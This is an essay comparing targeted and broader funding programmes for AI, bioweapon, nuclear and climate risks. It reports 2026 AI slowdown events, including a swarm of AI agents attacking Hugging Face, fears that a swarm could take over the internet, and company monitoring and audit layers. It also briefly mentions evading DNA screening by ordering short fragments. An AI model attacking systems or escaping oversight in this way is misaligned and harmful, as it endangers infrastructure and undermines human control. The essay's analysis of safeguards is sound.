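Choosing poor judges can cancel the benefit of experimenting. In the earlier example, a $1m trial raised the average result from 50 to 70.5 because the funder could recognise failure. If the judges mistook half of the failures for successes, the funder would often put the remaining $9m into a worthless project, and the average would drop to about 50.3, barely above the 50 expected without a trial.

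The dispute over the new Rethink Priorities fund shows that even explicit models raise the question of who judges. A commenter complained that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The organisation's chief executive disputed this description and replied that no effective altruist organisation, including his own, was unbiased on the question. He said that Rethink Priorities published its assumptions so that critics could point to a particular number and say why it was wrong. Publishing assumptions is a good safeguard for a spreadsheet, but it doesn't help critics challenge a judgement that nobody has written down.

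Fixing the criteria at the time of funding would let an applicant with an unusual idea get a hearing before working out how to measure it, and would prevent the applicant from redefining success after seeing the results. But the funder and the applicant would still have to agree on the criteria, which is hard if they disagree about evidence. The proposal also conflicts with the plan to expand projects that produce unexpected value. Binding criteria will miss a benefit that nobody foresaw, but if the funder can set them aside when something unforeseen looks valuable, the decision again depends on the funder's view of what is valuable.

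A review after 6 to 12 months would also favour quick projects over much of the systemic work the author wants to support. A citizens' assembly may take a year to organise and several more to affect a law, and the treaties on ozone and chemical weapons took over a decade.

For some projects, the two sides could agree on a test without agreeing about evidence in general. A funder could run a randomised trial of a retreat, like the one suggested earlier for grant-makers, and have specialists rate everyone's next research proposals without knowing who attended. Supporters would have to say beforehand that they expect better proposals, and sceptics would have to accept the ratings even without an explanation for them. If supporters replied that no outside observer could detect the benefit, the funder couldn't tell a retreat that works from one that doesn't, and so would have no basis for giving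 the retreat more money.

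## What would each approach do about AI, bioweapons, nuclear war and climate change?

A funder who has divided a budget between worldviews still has to choose projects. The choice is most pressing for AI, because companies and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to slow its development.

### AI: the first grants

A targeted programme would start with alignment research and evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to ignore its instructions. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a company whose model fails such a test should stop some of its research and alert its competitors, who would pause similar work. The companies would all resume once they had adequate precautions. A funder can check this kind of work within months, for instance by asking researchers to plant faults in a model and seeing whether the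 tests find them.

A broader programme would start with competition between companies, the concentration of power, and how well democracies can make decisions about AI. Jonah Wilberg observes that AI governance focuses on government policy and rules for companies, which mainly protects against chaos, the first of Schmachtenberger's two bad outcomes. He thinks equal attention to the second, authoritarian control, would change the field's priorities. A donor who agreed might pay for technical advisers to parliaments or legal help for whistleblowers.

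The broader aims can conflict with each other. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power but add a competitor to the race. A pact among the existing companies would ease the race but give them joint control over its speed.

*AI for Cultural Enlightenment*, a 2026 talk at the London Initiative for Safe AI, extends the broader programme to psychology. AI tools could help people forecast events, trace the source of a claim or negotiate agreements. But the speaker points out that people need fairly good judgement to recognise a good tool, and that many wait to see others use it first. The speaker would therefore study the social norms and personal qualities, such as humility, that make people willing to take good advice from a machine. These obstacles to adoption are real, but they matter less for some tools. Only a few governments would need to adopt software that checks whether countries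 are keeping to an AI treaty, so a donor could fund that first without waiting for culture to change.

Both programmes would pay for independent inspectors inside AI companies. Targeted funders want someone to confirm the test results, and broader ones want a check on the companies' power.

### The 2026 attempts to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It states that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

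Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that slowing down alone would put any AI company at too great a disadvantage. Governments were less constrained. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

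OpenAI did slow down alone in August, a month after a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up. In September the Associated Press reported a second OpenAI pause. By 26 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2.

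In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest case for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But he argued that current models are a "gold mine of insight", so researchers could now make good use of extra time.

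His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

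Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the proposed slowdown. Governments were less keen. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a board committee makes sure any problems are fixed. The accord doesn't set a common auditor or test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord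 creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Anthropic went further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller research projects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Hours after Anthropic's move, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

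In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also set out five principles for a US law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a general power to pace development. He opposed stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. At the start of December, his legal limits were still proposals.

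### Two readings of the slowdown

Someone who takes the rationality-centred approach can analyse these events by calculating how they affect the time available for alignment work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The time gained from a delay depends on competitors as well as on the company that waits.

Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous level of capability four weeks before its closest rival, but delays by six weeks. The rival then gets there first, and the world gains four weeks. The world would gain nothing if both companies had been on course to get there at the same time. If both delayed by six weeks, it would gain all six. Anthropic's delay may still make its own model safer and harder to steal, but a rule that binds every company delays the industry as a whole for longer.

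The calculation therefore leads to an institutional remedy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also starts from the aim of minimising existential risk and argues that it may be best to begin with regulation inside the United States. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A donor who never considers the metacrisis could still conclude from these arguments that the next dollar should go to helping legislators.

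Metacrisis theorists can see the same events as confirmation of their view. Employees and executives asked for slower progress, yet the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself caused much of the speedup. Both superpowers opposed the idea of a slowdown. This is roughly what the theory predicts, although METR's comparison mostly covers months before the companies took any of these measures.

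The theory also predicts that a company that holds back will lose out, but the evidence for that is weaker. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice. Nobody has seen how investors would react if a company stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

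The two readings differ most over who should control the pace. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule, and that a filing to investors in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. It adds that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Supporters of a broader programme would object to this control even if every decision turned out well, because a few companies would be deciding something that affects everyone.

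Targeted funders have their own reason to care about outside checks. A rival that can't verify a pause has little incentive to join it, and a delay that nobody joins may gain no time. Public control requires more than outside checks, since evaluators who reported only to the companies could confirm that a pause was real without giving citizens any say in it.

The accidents of 2026 could help show which programme deserves more money. Independent investigators could check whether the company involved in each one already knew of a precaution that would have prevented it. If nobody knew how to prevent most of the accidents, alignment research should come first. If companies knew what to do but skipped it to save time, a law and people to enforce it would help more than further research.

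### Bioweapons

The usual targeted measures against engineered pandemics are DNA-synthesis screening, early detection of outbreaks and protective equipment such as good masks. Screening has made the most progress recently. Scientists can order custom DNA by post. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a careful supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then sends, delays or refuses the order. AI may help someone design a pathogen, but the design is harmless until someone turns it into physical material.

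On 5 November 2026 the US government made such checks compulsory for purchases by researchers who receive federal money. They must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. The rules will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report. Kevin Esvelt of MIT called the policy a worthwhile start but noted that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), so an attacker might order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. The policy also excludes machines that laboratories already own. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may not get enough money for the work.

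NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the screening requirement to buyers who aren't federal grantees. A bill that would do this has been before the Senate since January. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says it would require all suppliers to screen and would set up a place to test new security tools. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for mandatory screening.

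Some suppliers want to be regulated too. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. This is a multipolar trap, and the proposed remedy is an ordinary law. Because the law would change incentives across the whole industry, screening is a systemic measure as well as a targeted one.

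In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers should screen orders, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers should be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

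If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised the order, 72 per cent would stop it. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success. If a refusal had no other consequence, the attacker could try again, and after five suppliers the chance of at least one success would be about 81 per cent (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped the attacker, the chance would stay close to 28 per cent. The value of screening therefore depends heavily on what suppliers do after they recognise an order and whether the police and other suppliers hear about it.

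A broader programme would look at the institutions around the technology. Treaty verification is an obvious place to work, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Hospitals with spare beds and staff would help in any outbreak. A laboratory where junior staff can report an accident without fear is less likely to hide a leak, and people who trust their health authorities are more likely to accept a vaccine.

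Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Wang's report, supports screening but calls it only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, since these help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. They also help if screening fails, and some targeted measures depend on them. Suppose a detection system finds an outbreak two weeks earlier, when cases are doubling every four days. The outbreak would be about an eleventh of the size it would otherwise have been when detected. But if there is only a 30 per cent chance that officials act on the warning, the expected benefit is less than a third of what it could be.

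Treaty verification is the weakest part of the broader list in the short run. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and governments have failed for decades to agree on inspections. DNA synthesis screening may spread across borders without a treaty. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, beyond the reach of American law, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to screen out of self-interest. Those conditions would not affect suppliers that never sell to Americans.

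### How much does AI help an attacker?

The case for hurrying depends partly on whether AI lets people without training make biological weapons. Language models do well in written biology tests, but laboratory work also needs manual skill that is hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps needed to build a virus. They randomly assigned the novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

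Four of the 77 people who had a language model (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the group with language models, so we can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

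The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. This treatment brings in extra safeguards but does not mean that OpenAI has shown that the model provides such help. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

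The trial and Anthropic's judgement are compatible because they concern different people. A model may greatly help a trained team even if it is of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The developers' claims are also harder to check, although Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists an outside review by SecureBio of the biological part of an Anthropic risk report, the first review of its kind.

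Masks and hospitals are worth having whoever AI helps, but the choice between screening and verification depends on whom it helps most. If AI mainly helps lone novices, who have to buy their DNA, screening is the better investment. If it mainly helps governments and well-funded groups, which can make their own, screening will stop fewer of them and verification becomes more valuable, despite its difficulty. A funder would therefore learn more from repeating the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, than from another written test.

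### When protection from one risk increases another

Surveillance that could stop a bioweapon attack could also help a dictator stay in power. The example below uses invented figures for the chance of each outcome this century, and ignores the small chance that both happen.

| | Bioweapon catastrophe | Lasting authoritarian control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Monitoring everyone | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
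| Monitoring only DNA orders and equipment | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

An analyst whose job is to reduce bioweapon risk would choose to monitor everyone, because this lowers the risk by one percentage point and the narrow system lowers it by only 0.6. Someone who looks at the whole table would choose the narrow system. Monitoring everyone is worse than doing nothing, because it raises the risk of authoritarian control by more than it lowers the risk from bioweapons.

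The total treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. If lasting authoritarian control is *w* times as bad as a bioweapon catastrophe, monitoring everyone scores 2 + 2.5*w* and the narrow system scores 2.4 + 1.1*w*, where lower is better. Monitoring everyone is better only if *w* is below about 0.29. Ranking risks only by extinction means setting *w* at zero for any dictatorship that people survive, which favours monitoring everyone even though it is more dangerous overall.

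The rationality-centred approach can handle this conflict once someone has included both risks in the same assessment. But if specialists assess AI, pandemics and war separately, each may assume that the harm to freedom is someone else's responsibility. The broader approach is most useful here, because its supporters look for the second bad outcome while trying to avoid the first.

Researchers could replace these invented figures with better ones by looking at how often governments have given up surveillance powers after an emergency, and whether courts or expiry dates made a difference. Security teams could test whether a narrow system catches nearly as many simulated attackers as a wide one. If it did, the conflict would mostly disappear.

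Even the narrow system involves a compromise between secrecy and public accountability. Sentinel Bio wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers are careless, but hiding this also prevents citizens from finding out whether the rules work. Inspectors could report the details to a court or a parliamentary committee and publish only a summary.

The same conflict appears in the argument over AI. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would overtake the democracies. A worldwide halt would remove that fear only if someone could inspect data centres everywhere, and the inspectors' powers would need limits.

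### Nuclear war and climate change

On nuclear war, a targeted programme would first try to prevent an accidental launch. It might fund work on hotlines, on giving leaders more time to check a warning, and on keeping AI out of launch decisions. A broader programme would prioritise relations between the great powers and arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026. Both programmes have reason to support talks on a replacement, which could reduce the number of missiles and get officials who distrust each other to meet regularly.

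Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent for nuclear war covers only the direct risk, and nuclear war could matter more as a risk factor. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war this century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would directly end humanity's prospects, which together give Ord's 0.1 per cent. If a war that people survived also raised the later risk from AI and engineered pandemics by 10 percentage points, the chance of such a war would add about 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. The total from nuclear war would then be about 0.6 per cent, six times the direct risk.

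On that figure, AI would still be about 17 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If the two were equally tractable, nuclear war would take priority only if it received less than a seventeenth as much money as AI risk. Private funding for nuclear security is small, and it fell when the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, decided to leave the field. But counting government spending on diplomacy makes the problem look less neglected.

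The 10-point increase is a guess, and the true change could even be a decrease. The Second World War sped up the development of the atomic bomb, and the survivors of a nuclear war might take similar risks with AI. But a nuclear war might also destroy the factories that make advanced chips and delay AI by decades. Case studies of how earlier wars affected dangerous research would help narrow the range.

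Climate change is harder to move up the list. Ord also put its direct risk at 0.1 per cent, but the world spends well over $1tn a year on addressing it. If its effects on war and migration raised the risk to 0.6 per cent, and AI safety received $1bn a year, an extra dollar would still remove roughly 17,000 times as much risk from AI as from climate change, assuming equal tractability. Counting climate change as a risk factor in this way lowers the ratio from about 100,000, but AI still ranks higher.

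A rationality-centred funder working on climate change would look for neglected parts of the problem, such as cleaner ways to make cement, or for campaigns that redirect large government budgets. A funder with a broader worldview would study why economies depend on fossil fuels and why politicians discount the future. They might also value a forest or a way of life that could disappear without threatening human survival. Both funders could support a carbon price, since it cuts emissions by changing incentives across the economy.

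Evidence that droughts or crop failures often push nuclear powers towards war would strengthen the case for climate work as a way to reduce existential risk. The evidence would have to separate the effect of weather from that of weak governments, which make both hunger and war more likely. It would also have to show a very large effect to outweigh the difference in funding.

### Choice of risk and choice of remedy

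On AI and bioweapons, the two programmes mostly disagree about the remedy. Schmachtenberger, like most effective altruists, considers AI an especially prominent danger, and nobody in the debate dismisses engineered pandemics. A funder can therefore move money from alignment research to competition policy, or from DNA screening to hospitals, without changing their ranking of the risks.

The approaches disagree about whether to fund work on nuclear war and climate change at all. A funder who counts only the direct risk of extinction may give this work nothing, while one who also counts indirect effects, or who cares about more than extinction, may give it a good deal. A similar question arises for lasting authoritarian control, which some rankings don't treat as a risk.

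| Risk | Targeted programme's first choice | Broader programme's first choice | Shared ground | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Alignment research and evaluations | Competition, concentrated power and democratic capacity | Independent inspectors; rules that bind every company | Remedy |
| Bioweapons | DNA screening, early detection and masks | Verification, health systems, laboratory culture and public trust | Mandatory screening; preparation for any pandemic | Remedy |
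| Nuclear war | Preventing accidental launch | Relations between great powers | Arms control | Risk and remedy |
| Climate change | Neglected technologies, if anything | Fossil-fuel dependence and short-term politics | A carbon price | Mostly risk |
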